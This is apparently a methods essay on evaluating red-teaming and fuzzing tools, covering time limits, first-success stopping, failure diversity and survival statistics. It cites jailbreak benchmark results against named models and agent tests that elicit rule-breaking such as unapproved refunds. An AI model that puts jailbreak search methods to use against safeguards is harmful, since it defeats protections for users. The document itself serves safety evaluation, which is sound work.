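In the study, longer runs were better when there were about 120 hours in total. With about 240 hours, adding runs helped more than extending each run beyond 12 hours. This fits the advice of Paaßen and colleagues to prefer more runs once the limit is long enough. However, the study ranked fuzzers by how consistent their results were from run to run, and ranking them by the number of bugs found might lead to a different conclusion. The 12-hour figure also applies only to the fuzzers and programs in the study.

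### Checking whether a comparison ran long enough

The evaluator can also use the data to judge whether the limit was adequate. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, propose a test for fuzzers. In theory, a comparison has run long enough when every fuzzer's rate of triggering bugs is close to the rate it would settle at if it ran forever. Nobody can observe that long-run rate, so they substitute a pooled rate, which is the number of bugs found by all the fuzzers together divided by the running time. If rᵢ(T) is the rate of fuzzer i after time T and r(T) is the pooled rate, the comparison passes when

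max |rᵢ(T) − r(T)| ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over all the fuzzers and ε is a tolerance the evaluator chooses. A comparison that fails the test is too short. One that passes may still be too short, since the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

They use the rate of triggering bugs because the number of distinct bugs can level off when a fuzzer is stuck, making the count look settled even though the search has only stalled.

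Xu and colleagues ran nine fuzzers on 18 programs for 72 hours each. Many fuzzers needed 24 hours to meet the tolerance on the video program ffmpeg, while even 47 hours were not enough on harfbuzz, which arranges text for display. In their plots, the more familiar measures pointed to different stopping times, 14 hours for code coverage and 71 for bug counts.

The test has two weaknesses. The tolerance has no natural value, and in their examples Xu and colleagues took it from the gaps they had observed after 6 and 24 hours. The gap can also shrink without any fuzzer improving. Between 6 and 24 hours, the largest gap fell from 0.73 to 0.17 on one program and from 4.70 to 1.14 on another. Both fell roughly fourfold, as they would if the difference in bug counts stayed the same and was divided by four times as many hours. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a limit is too short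 than passing it is that a limit is long enough.

It also doesn't fit first-success stopping, because a run that ends at its first success has no later rate to measure. A simpler check for red teaming is to compare the results at half the limit with those at the full limit. If the methods' ranking has changed, or a gap between them has changed by more than the evaluator cares about, the limit is too short to rank them.

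In He and colleagues' JailbreakBench results, only the first-place method, ReNeLLM, passes this check. No other method came within 20 points of it at either limit. Rainbow Teaming and TAP were level at 50 calls, but Rainbow Teaming was 5.6 points ahead at 100. Rainbow Teaming also went from 3.4 points behind random sampling to 1.4 behind, and might have overtaken it with another 100 calls.

### Choosing a winner from a curve

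Readers want to know which method to use, and publishing whole curves is sometimes enough to show them. Hoos and Stützle say that one algorithm dominates another if its success rate is never lower and is higher at some limits. ReNeLLM dominates the other methods in the JailbreakBench table in this sense, at least at the limits shown, so anyone who cares only about target calls can ignore the choice of limit.

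When curves cross, the winner depends on how long the user will search and how much a delay matters. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) shows how to combine these two factors into a single score. It starts with six conditions on a person's preferences between algorithms, such as consistency and preferring a solution to none. It then proves that anyone who meets these conditions ranks algorithms by the average of some score that depends on when a run succeeds and when its time limit arrives.

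In the simplest case, the user knows the limit and any success before it is equally valuable. The score is then just the success rate at that limit. If the limit is uncertain, the score is an average of the success rates at the possible limits, weighted by how likely each one is:

score = Σ w_B × ASR@B,

where w_B is the probability that the limit will be B.

For example, suppose a tester will be able to make either five calls per goal or 100, and has to choose between random sampling and TAP. On the JailbreakBench averages, TAP is 9.2 points ahead at five calls and sampling is 7.0 points ahead at 100. If q is the probability of having 100 calls, sampling is the better choice when

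7.0q > 9.2(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 57%. The curves supply the two gaps, and the tester supplies q.

If every limit up to some maximum is equally likely, the score is the area under the success curve divided by that maximum. Klees and colleagues considered a similar measure for fuzzers, the area under a plot of crashes found over time. They warned that it should not replace the plot, because it could rank a fuzzer that steadily finds five crashes above one that finds ten at the last moment. The area is a sensible score for someone who may have to stop at any time, but not for someone who knows they will have the full time.

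The choice of weights can change which method ranks highest. Graham and colleagues rescored part of the 2021 International SAT Competition, in which programs race to solve logic problems, and each scoring function they tried gave a different top three. When they chose among 972 settings of one such program, picking the best setting under the wrong scoring function could lose as much as 37% of the value available under the right one.

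A researcher could still choose weights that favour a new method, just as they could choose a favourable limit. Writing the weights down before the runs makes this harder, and publishing the curve lets readers who expect a different limit calculate their own score.

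## Stopping at the first success or searching on

A run that never succeeds ends at the time limit, but the evaluator can choose whether a successful run stops at its first success or uses the rest of its budget to look for more failures in the target. Stopping is enough to show whether a method can reach a goal. However, it reveals little about what else is wrong with the target, and it can favour a method that finds the same fault over and over.

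### What stopping early is good for

As in software testing, stopping early suits goals with a yes-or-no answer, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends only on that answer for each goal. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries attack strategies on a language-model agent one after another, up to a fixed number, until one works, and records which one it was.

Stopping also saves money on goals that are already solved. In the invented example, with a limit of 600 seconds, runs end after an average of 190 seconds for sampling and 20 for the trained attacker. If every run continued to the limit, sampling would take about three times as long and the trained attacker 30 times as long. The savings can be large in practice too, because successes tend to come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the methods that revise their inputs step by step had most of their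 successes in the first few steps. These were all first successes, so they don't show what the methods would have found by continuing on a solved goal.

A shorter search also produces less harmful material. With the 159 goals that Hughes and colleagues used and ten runs on each, the trained attacker would elicit about 1,590 harmful responses if every run stopped at its first success, and about 47,700 if every run made all 300 calls. Someone has to store those responses safely and check them for false successes. If the target is an agent with access to real accounts, each extra successful attack could also do damage.

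### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a customer-service agent can fail in three ways. It invents a fact on 1% of random calls, issues a refund without asking for confirmation on 0.1%, and changes another customer's booking on 0.01%. If no call produces two failures, 1.11% of calls fail, and finding the first one takes about 90 calls on average (1/0.0111). That first failure is an invented fact in 90% of runs, an unconfirmed refund in 9%, and a changed booking in 0.9%. A run that stops at the first failure will therefore almost always miss the changed booking, which is the failure the company would most want to know about.

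The table shows what a longer search would find.

| Calls | Chance of an invented fact | Chance of an unconfirmed refund | Chance of a changed booking | Average number of kinds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 9% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 2.6 |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% | 2.95 |

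Finding the changed booking alone takes 10,000 calls on average. The search takes an average of 90 calls to find the first kind, whichever that is, another 829 to find a second and another 9,172 to find the last.

The time to first success can't predict how many more calls a search needs to find the remaining kinds of failure, because it depends only on the total failure rate. A target with three kinds of failure at 0.37% each also takes 90 calls on average to produce its first failure, but finding all three kinds takes about 500 calls on average. A third target, with a single kind of failure at 1.11%, would have the same 90-call average as the other two, but searching on would reveal no new kinds.

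Repeated runs recover some of this information if the evaluator records which kind of failure ended each run. A hundred sampling runs, each stopped at its first success, use about 9,000 calls in total and have a 60% chance of finding the changed booking at least once. One continuous run of 9,000 calls has the same chance, because restarts don't affect sampling. But a method that learns may find the same easy failure after every restart.

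### Estimating the cost of the next kind

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, since they want to know how many they have not yet seen. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. It uses the Good-Turing estimator to calculate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of behaviour. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it, the estimate is the fraction of samples that have occurred exactly once. For a search,

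U = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests so far),

and 1/U is the expected number of tests before the next new kind.

For example, after 1,000 calls a search might have found ten invented facts and one unconfirmed refund. Only the refund has appeared exactly once, so U is 1/1,000 and the next new kind should take about 1,000 more calls. The true figure is 10,000 calls; the estimate is rough because there are so few kinds to count.

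The estimate is even less useful at the first success, when only one kind of failure has been seen, and only once. If that failure took 90 calls to appear, the estimate is that the next new kind will take another 90, but the true average is 829. The estimator relies on repeated failures to show that the search is finding kinds of failure it has already found, and stopping at the first success prevents those repeats. The estimator also assumes that tests are independent random draws, so it suits repeated sampling better than a method that learns from earlier results.

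### STELLAR and its successor

STELLAR, the evolutionary tool for testing language-model applications, searches until a fixed time limit. It describes each test by features such as topic, politeness and spelling mistakes, and a language model turns these into a request. The search combines and alters the features of requests that drew poor responses. Sorokin and colleagues gave it two hours to find unsafe answers from each of six models, and three hours for each test of two in-car navigation assistants. They compared it with random combinations of features and with a method that systematically covers combinations of four features at a time. In the safety tests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a grid of features.

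Each method had six runs per target. The researchers removed nearly identical requests and found that STELLAR had exposed about 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

A comparison that stopped at the first failure could easily have missed this difference. STELLAR runs 20 random tests before evolution begins. In a later experiment with the same two-hour limit, random search found 77 failures against GPT-4o in roughly 900 tests. At that rate, 20 random tests would include at least one failure 83% of the time, so most STELLAR runs would have stopped before evolution began.

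To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all the methods, grouped similar ones into clusters, and calculated the share of clusters in which each method had found at least one failure. Random search covered more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models in the safety tests, including Mistral 7B, where it covered 92% against STELLAR's 82%. The two tied on GPT-4o, and STELLAR was slightly ahead on GPT-5-Chat, 98% to 96%. Sorokin and colleagues attribute random search's good results mainly to weaker targets, where many kinds of failure are easy to trigger.

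Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) then tried to make the search itself more varied. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* introduces two new versions, which favour tests that differ from failures already found and regularly replace some of the tests that did not fail. STELLAR-D chooses the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS chooses those least like the earlier failures. Every method had two hours per run and was tested on 18 combinations of application and model. The experiments took more than 48 days and included over a million tests.

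A method that finds more failures has more chances to find one in each cluster. The researchers therefore drew equal-sized samples from each method's failures 20 times before calculating coverage. The table shows the averages for the six models in the safety tests.

| Method | Failures found in two hours | Clusters covered by equal-sized samples |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
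| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| Four-feature combinations | 83 | 61% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| Random search | 77 | 65% |

STELLAR found the most failures but covered fewer clusters than every method except ASTRAL. Random search found the fewest failures and covered the most clusters. On BMW's navigation assistant, however, STELLAR-DS covered 99% of clusters and found an average of 147 failures, while random search covered 94% and found 125. STELLAR also covered 94% and found 196. Rewarding variety can therefore increase both failures found and clusters covered compared with random search, at least on some applications.

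Equal-sized samples show how varied a method's failures are, but not how many kinds it found in two hours. STELLAR's 207 failures might cover more clusters than random search's 77. Reporting both figures would be useful, because a developer who plans to read every failure needs the total number of clusters, while one who can read only 50 needs the number in equal-sized samples.

The researchers chose the two-hour limit because the rate of finding failures levelled off before then in preliminary experiments. In the first study, they also took a stable ratio of failures to tests as a sign that the search had run long enough. But the ratio can be stable whether the failures are all of one kind or new kinds are still appearing, so it would be better to plot the number of clusters reached over time.

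### When a method keeps finding the same bug

*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition can affect a comparison. The tool tests customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It extracts business rules from each agent's instructions and tools, adds some that any such business would expect, and aims each test at one rule, such as one that lets customers change only their own bookings.

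They compared AgenTest with three rivals on agents powered by two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Two people checked every violation the rivals reported and every AgenTest run. They counted each broken rule as one bug, however many runs broke it.

AgenTest found 89 bugs with DeepSeek and 121 with Qwen, while the three rivals together found 26 and 49. The next table compares AgenTest with IntellAgent, the strongest rival, which generates conversations from combinations of company policies.

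| Measure | AgenTest, DeepSeek | IntellAgent, DeepSeek | AgenTest, Qwen | IntellAgent, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct bugs | 89 | 20 | 121 | 41 |
| Tests per distinct bug | 17.0 | 51.0 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Average number of tests that hit each bug | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 8.4 |

The other methods also needed more tests per bug than AgenTest. The handwritten tasks in τ²-bench needed 55.6 with DeepSeek and 34.8 with Qwen. MANTRA, which generates tasks with automatic checks, needed 110 with DeepSeek and 55 with Qwen.

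IntellAgent mostly kept finding the same problem. With DeepSeek, 70 of its 93 failing conversations broke the same rule, which forbids the agent from stating information that neither the customer nor a tool has supplied. With Qwen, 169 of 280 broke it. IntellAgent's design does not steer it towards rules it has not yet tested.

This repetition helps IntellAgent when the budget is small. Quan and colleagues estimated how many bugs each method would find with fewer tests by averaging over random selections of its runs. IntellAgent was slightly ahead at small budgets, but AgenTest led at every budget above 44 tests with DeepSeek and above 178 with Qwen. Stopping at the first success would also have favoured IntellAgent, because with Qwen about one in four of its conversations exposed a bug, compared with about one in ten AgenTest runs.

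The count depends on AgenTest's own list of rules, which could favour AgenTest, although every confirmed violation found by a rival method matched a rule on the list. The rival methods also found 20 bugs with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen that AgenTest missed. Most of these arose in long conversations where the customer wanted several things, whereas AgenTest tests one rule at a time.

The researchers did not count violations of one rule in the agents' instructions, the rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. With DeepSeek, the agents broke this rule in 69% of the tests that used default customer behaviour. If these violations had counted and each search had stopped at its first success, about nine in ten searches would have ended within two tests, nearly all with the same finding.

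A search can repeat failures more often when a better model guides it. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which simulated roads would make a self-driving car leave the track. Each search method used the predictions to propose 50 roads, which the researchers tried in the simulator. They removed exact copies of failures already recorded during the car's training and grouped the remaining failures by how the car had left the track.

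When the new model guided an evolutionary search that started from known failures, about 37 of the 50 roads caused a crash, but 33 of those were exact copies. The remaining four or so fell into an average of 1.1 clusters. Less accurate models guiding the same search covered more clusters. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate model kept the search close to roads it had already identified as dangerous, while the less accurate ones let it move farther away. The accurate model would have scored very well on time to first failure.

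The accuracy was harmful only when combined with that search. When the same model instead ranked 3,000 random roads and proposed the 50 it ranked most dangerous, it found an average of 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. It also covered more clusters than the alternatives in most of the other experiments. The risk for red teaming is greatest when a search starts from a library of successful attacks and gets its highest scores for repeating them.

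### The rising cost of new bugs

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied how quickly new kinds of failure appear as a search continues, using two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs and more than four years of processor time. Doubling the computing power halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. But the computing power needed to find more bugs in the same amount of time grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

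Their explanation starts with the expected number of kinds found after n random tests. If kind i appears with probability pᵢ on each test, this number is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

A kind is unlikely to appear until n approaches 1/pᵢ, and almost certain to have appeared once n is several times larger. In the example of the customer-service agent, the three kinds come within reach at about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls, so each new kind costs about ten times as many calls as the last. More generally, if the frequencies are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude,

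S(n) ≈ a + b ln n,

and each new kind multiplies the number of tests needed by e^(1/b). In the customer-service example, b is about 0.43 and the multiplier is 10.

The result holds only under certain conditions:

- The search method stays the same. A better way of generating tests can find new bugs without the same increase in cost.
- A few kinds of failure are common and many are rare, roughly following a power law. The result does not hold if there is only one kind left or if all kinds are equally likely.
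- The machines share their discoveries instantly and lose no time coordinating. In practice they do lose time, so new bugs cost even more.

The evidence for bugs is also less direct than the headline suggests. Böhme and Falk took results from single machines and divided the times, treating a discovery after 60 minutes on one machine as a discovery after 30 minutes on two. They did not run the fuzzers on increasingly large groups of machines.

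One of the fuzzers, LibFuzzer, also stops at its first crash. The researchers used it to count vulnerabilities across 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. Since each run could add only one vulnerability to the count, the curve shows how many programs had crashed, and it resembles an ASR curve over 25 goals more than a count of the bugs in one program. The evidence for repeated discoveries within a program comes from measures of how much code the fuzzers reached.

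New kinds of failure do not arrive at a steady rate, so a first failure after 90 calls does not mean that 900 calls will reveal ten kinds. One success also can't show how fast the number of calls needed to find each new kind will rise, because estimating b requires at least two points, and preferably many more. Even a long run can mislead, as on the program libxml2, where progress unexpectedly sped up late in the search. When the researchers continued for three months, they found two phases, each of which fitted the law but at a different rate.

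### Does the cost rise for language models too?

Nobody seems to have tested the law directly on language models. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) assume a similar relationship for errors in a fixed application, such as reviewing contracts, where the number of kinds discovered grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Existing classifications of model errors have about 8 to 20 categories, based on roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures. Arbuzov and colleagues use these figures to derive a cautious value of 1.85 for b, with n counting failures instead of tests. If growth follows this limit closely, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures.

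However, they present the relationship as an assumption. Each classification gives only a final total, and nobody has measured how the number of categories grew as failures accumulated, which Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the missing test. They also discuss an alternative from the study of vocabulary, in which the number of categories grows as a power of the number of failures, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. With an exponent of 0.5, going from 10 categories to 15 would take only 2.25 times as many failures. The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about whether to keep searching.

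The power law that *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites from Hughes and colleagues describes how many goals have at least one success after a given number of attempts. It does not describe how many different failures exist for each goal, so ASR curves do not settle whether to keep searching after the first success.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.86, so a target that fails quickly may also tend to fail in more ways. But this correlation is across target models, and the STELLAR results show that the search method that finds the most failures can find some of the least varied. A model with more failures could also have more clusters simply because there are more failures to group.

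The AgenTest results partly show how the number of tests needed to find each new bug grows. With DeepSeek, AgenTest found an average of 20 bugs in 278 tests, 45 in 660 and 89 in all 1,512. It needed about 14 tests per new bug in the first 278 tests and about 19 in the last 852, which is far from exponential growth. This does not contradict Böhme and Falk, because AgenTest deliberately targets different rules instead of drawing tests at random. The results suggest that changing the method can help more than running it for longer. AgenTest broke only six rules in 504 tests with default customer behaviour, and most of the 89 bugs came from varying the simulated customer's behaviour.

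A direct test on a language model would be simple but expensive. Researchers could sample one target many thousands of times, drawing inputs the same way throughout, then classify every failure by kind and plot the number of kinds against the number of calls. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would support the law.

### Choosing between the two designs

A run should stop at the first success if finding a second failure on the same goal would not change what anyone does. This is usually the case when the goals are specific, such as sending one particular phishing link, and the purpose is to rank methods by how reliably or quickly they reach those goals. If developers will use the failures to repair the target, they need to know about the rare kinds too, so the search should continue to the time limit. It should also continue if the goal is so broad or the target so weak that every method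 succeeds almost at once.

When both questions matter, one set of runs can answer them:

1. When a run has its first confirmed success, record the time and the number of target calls.
2. Let the search continue unchanged until the limit. If the method can't continue after a success, restart it with a new random seed and keep the original clock running.
3. Save every later failure and check it in the same way as the first.
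4. Group the failures from all methods together, using a rule chosen before the runs begin.
5. Report the time to first success, the total number of failures, and the number of kinds found as the budget was spent.

Continuing a run after its first success does not change what happened before that point, so the evaluator can still calculate the ASR and the time to first success from the same data.

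The grouping rule needs care because it decides what counts as a new kind. Grouping by which business rule was broken gives categories a clear meaning, but it requires a list of rules. Clustering similar text is easier, but one underlying fault can appear in several clusters, and the number of clusters depends on the settings. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number of clusters from 2 to 40 so that it didn't rely on one setting. Evaluators can do the same, and should be cautious if the winner changes.

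Searching on after the first success takes a lot of extra time, but the evaluator doesn't have to do it in every run. With ten runs per goal, they could choose one at random before starting and let only that one continue to the time limit. In the invented example, the average sampling run would then last 231 seconds, up from 190 if every run stopped at its first success, and the average trained-attacker run would last 78 seconds, up from 20. The trained attacker would produce about 6,200 harmful responses, compared with about 47,700 if every run continued to the limit. The estimate of how many kinds of failure each method finds would be less precise, but the time to first success would still come from all ten runs.

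## Analysing runs that stop early or run out of time

Each successful run has a time to first success, and runs that reached the limit without success are censored. How the evaluator treats censored runs can decide which method looks better. In these invented data, each method has ten runs on one goal and a limit of 600 seconds.

| Method | Times of successful runs, in seconds | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
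| A | 50, 80, 100, 120, 150 | 5 |
| B | 150, 200, 250, 300, 350, 400, 450, 500, 550 | 1 |

Method A succeeds quickly or not at all. Method B is slow but nearly always gets there.

### Three averages of the same runs

Let n be the number of runs, k the number that succeeded, Σt the sum of their times and L the limit.

| Average, in seconds | Formula | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
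| Mean over successes | Σt / k | 100 | 350 | How long does a run take if it succeeds within the limit? |
| Capped mean | (Σt + (n − k)L) / n | 350 | 375 | How long does a run last if the tester gives up at the limit? |
| Estimated time with restarts | (Σt + (n − k)L) / k | 700 | 417 | How long does a success take if the tester starts again after every failed run? |

A looks 3.5 times as fast as B on the first measure, slightly faster on the second and much slower on the third.

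The mean over successes is the most misleading because it leaves out the runs in which a method did worst. An improvement can even make a method look worse. If A's five failed runs had succeeded at 590 seconds, A would be a better method, but its mean over successes would rise from 100 seconds to 345. This mean also can't exceed the time limit, however slow the method is. A sampling method that needs ten hours on average would succeed in fewer than 2% of 600-second runs, and those successes would take about 300 seconds on average. In the earlier example, sampling and rewriting take 200 and 333 seconds on average without a limit, but their successful runs within 600 seconds would average only 169 and 218.

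The capped mean, which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time, comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how many steps, out of a maximum of 20, agents waited before making a claim that ended their run. In red teaming, it gives the average time a tester will spend on a goal, but it treats a failed run the same as a success in the last second. It also depends on the limit. If the limit were 900 seconds and none of the six failed runs succeeded in the extra time, the capped means would be 500 seconds for A and 405 for B, which reverses the order.

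The third formula, from Hoos and Stützle, adds the expected time lost on failed runs to the average time of a successful run. A has one failed run for every success, so its estimate is 100 + 600 = 700 seconds. This estimate also depends on when the tester gives up. If A restarted after 150 seconds instead of 600, the estimate would fall to 250 seconds, and A would beat B. But that cutoff looks good partly because we chose it after seeing the data.

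The estimate doesn't exist if no run succeeds. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) deals with a similar problem, in which a model may give an unsafe response only once in a million samples while the budget allows perhaps ten samples per prompt. Censoring can bias direct predictions of the waiting time, so the paper's method predicts a lower bound instead. A red-teamer can also calculate a lower bound by hand. If ten runs of 300 independent calls produce no successes, the red-teamer can be 95% confident that the chance of success per call is below about 0.1% (3/3,000), and therefore that the average wait is at least about 1,000 calls.

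Brglez (2018), in *On Uncensored Mean First-Passage-Time Performance Experiments with Multiwalk in R^p*, prefers to avoid censoring. He runs each optimiser with at least 100 seeds and calls a comparison of two optimisers reliable if at least one has no censored runs. He reports that rankings become less reliable as the share of censored runs grows, and criticises an earlier comparison in which that share ranged from 21% to 75%. Red-teamers can't always avoid censoring, because a target may never fail on some goals, however long the limit.

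### Comparing success rates

Arcuri and Briand recommend comparing success rates with Fisher's exact test. In the example, 14 of the 20 runs succeeded, 5 of ten with one method and 9 of ten with the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would decide how the 14 successes were split between them. The test calculates the probability that chance would produce a split at least as unlikely as this one. That probability, the p-value, is about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

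Ten runs of each method are therefore too few to confirm even a difference between 50% and 90%. If B's last run had also succeeded, p would have been 0.03, so a single run can move the result across the 0.05 threshold. With 20 runs each and the same success rates, p would be about 0.01. If the true rates are 50% and 90%, an evaluator needs about 25 runs of each method for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. If they are 95% and 84%, as for sampling and rewriting, the same chance requires about 130 runs of each.

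With thousands of runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Arcuri and Briand also ask for an effect size. For success rates they suggest the odds ratio. If A succeeds a times and B succeeds b times in n runs each, B's odds relative to A's are

ψ = [(b + 0.5) / (n − b + 0.5)] / [(a + 0.5) / (n − a + 0.5)].

The added halves prevent division by zero. Here ψ is 6.3, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 51. The interval is more informative than the p-value alone because it shows that the data are compatible with B being anything from slightly worse than A to far better.

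The evaluator can repeat Fisher's test at shorter limits without any new runs, by treating every later success as a failure.

| Limit, in seconds | A's successes | B's successes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 450 | 5 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 600 | 5 | 9 | 0.14 |

The evidence for A at 150 seconds and for B at 600 seconds is equally strong. Arcuri and Briand suggest testing at half the limit when success rates at the full limit don't show a difference between the methods. But an evaluator who tries many limits and reports the one with the lowest p-value will often find a difference where none exists.

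The same danger arises when comparing many methods. If all methods were equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm in Z independent tests at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95^Z. Eleven methods make 55 pairs, for which the formula gives 94%. This is only a rough guide, because the tests share data and so aren't independent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the threshold by Z. Arcuri and Briand advise against it because it tempts researchers to leave out methods that did badly, and because a tester has to choose some method anyway and should use the available evidence. The second argument is convincing for a tester choosing a tool, but weaker for a paper claiming that its new method beats ten others, where some adjustment seems reasonable. If researchers publish every p-value, readers can make their own adjustment.

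### Comparing whole curves

The success curves show the difference between A and B more clearly than an average does. A's curve reaches 50% at 150 seconds and stays there. B's reaches 50% at 350 seconds, passes A's at 400 and ends at 90%. Both curves are imprecise because each is based on only ten runs. The 95% confidence interval for the final success rate is 19% to 81% for A and 56% to almost 100% for B.

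Hoos and Stützle give another reason to publish the curve. Suppose an algorithm takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and a user wants to know how long to run it for a 99% chance of success. A user who knows only the mean can only be sure that 10,000 seconds is enough. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds. If the user also knows that the chance of success stays constant during a run, 460 seconds is enough.

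A log-rank test compares two success curves over their whole length. Each time a run succeeds, the test uses the number of runs each method still has in progress to calculate A's expected share of that success if the methods were equally good. At 200 seconds, five of A's runs and nine of B's are still going, so A's expected share is 5/14. These shares add up to 6.6 expected successes for A, which had 5. The p-value is about 0.38.

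This result is weak because the curves cross. In the first 150 seconds A had five successes, against 2.6 expected under the log-rank test, and afterwards it had none, against 4.0 expected. The early lead and the later deficit partly cancel out. The log-rank test works best when one method is ahead by a similar factor throughout. If a pilot suggests that the curves will cross, the evaluator should instead choose a limit in advance, or a set of weighted limits.

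The Vargha-Delaney effect size, Â, asks how often a run of A would beat a run of B. Take every possible pair of one run from each method, and count the share in which A succeeds first, with ties counting as half. Arcuri and Briand give a shortcut. Rank all the runs from slowest to fastest, with the failed runs tied in last place, and let R be the sum of A's ranks. If A has m runs and B has n, then

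Â = (R/m − (m + 1)/2) / n.

Here R is 107 and Â is 0.52, so the two methods are almost equally likely to win a race. The Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the same ranks, gives a p-value of about 0.9. The failed runs can be included because they all took longer than every successful run. Only the order among them is unknown, and it could move Â no further than 0.495 or 0.545. Even with Â near 0.5, the better method depends on the time available. A is the better choice for a tester with two minutes, and B is better for one with ten minutes who can't restart.

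### Comparing only the successful runs

Arcuri and Briand also suggest applying the U test to the times of successful runs only, to compare speed when the success rates show no statistically or practically significant difference. On the invented data, Fisher's test found no significant difference, so an evaluator who looked only at its p-value would go on to compare A's five times with B's nine. A is faster in 44 of the 45 pairs and tied in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. This would badly mislead the evaluator, who would report that the methods are equally reliable and that A is much faster, although A failed in half its runs.

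The first mistake is to treat a non-significant result from ten runs as evidence of equality. A gap between 50% and 90% is large in practice, so the data don't meet Arcuri and Briand's full condition. The second mistake is to compare the fastest half of A's runs with the fastest nine-tenths of B's. Comparing the fastest five runs of each method would be fairer. Their means are 100 and 250 seconds, so A is still quicker early on, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.5.

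The suggestion is reasonable when both methods succeed in nearly every run, because the test then leaves out few runs. Otherwise, it is safer to rank all the runs, including the failures.

### Runs that errors cut short

When every failed run lasts the full 600 seconds, the success curve is simply the share of runs that have succeeded by each moment. That no longer works if some runs end early for other reasons, such as a service error at the company that hosts the target. The Kaplan-Meier estimate can handle such runs. If dᵢ runs succeed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ runs were still in progress just before it, the estimated share of runs without a success by time t is

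S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all success times up to t.

The success curve is 1 − S(t). When every run has the same time limit, the fractions in S(t) cancel, leaving the share of runs that have not succeeded by time t. For A, 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/10.

Now suppose service errors end two of B's runs at 420 seconds, when four are still in progress. Without the errors, three of the four would have succeeded and one would have failed. The errors are equally likely to hit any two of the four. The table shows B's estimated success rate at 600 seconds.

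| Treatment of the interrupted runs | Errors hit two future successes | Errors hit the future failure and one success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Leave them out | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Kaplan-Meier | 80% | 100% | 90% |

Only the Kaplan-Meier estimate matches the true 90% on average, though it is 10 points off in each case. It counts an interrupted run as having no success in the first 420 seconds and assumes nothing about what would have happened next.

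The estimate is reliable only if interruptions are unrelated to a run's chance of success. A random outage meets this condition, but an account suspension for suspicious requests does not, because the suspended runs may have been unusually close to success or unusually far from it. If the goal is to measure how dangerous a method is to that provider's service, a suspension should count as a failed run.

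Evaluators also need the Kaplan-Meier estimate when they limit one resource and plot success against another. Under a 600-second limit, one failed rewriting run might end after 50 target calls and another after 70, depending on how busy the servers were. On a plot of success against target calls, these runs are censored at different points, even if neither had an error.

### Two studies from 2026

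*Helpful to a Fault* applies survival analysis to jailbreaks, in which an attacker gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. The search tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 test prompts (44 harmful tasks in four versions each). A strategy is a plan for a conversation of up to ten turns. The researchers measured time to first success by the number of strategies tried, treated prompts on which all ten failed as censored, and drew Kaplan-Meier curves. Since every prompt had the same limit, these curves match the plain success curves.

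To summarise a curve they introduced the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD. If D(s) is the share of prompts on which one of the first s strategies succeeded, then

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10).

In effect, a prompt scores 10 points if the first strategy works, 9 if the second does, 1 if the tenth does and none if they all fail. RMJD is the average score. Two targets with the same ASR of 50% could therefore have very different RMJDs: 5 if every success came at the first strategy, and 0.5 if every success came at the last.

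In this study, RMJD ranked the models in much the same order as ASR. Among five models released in 2025, the English prompts had an ASR of 85% on Qwen3-Next, 68% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% on Gemini 3 Flash, 44% on GPT-5.1 and 29% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was also consistent across different numbers of strategies.

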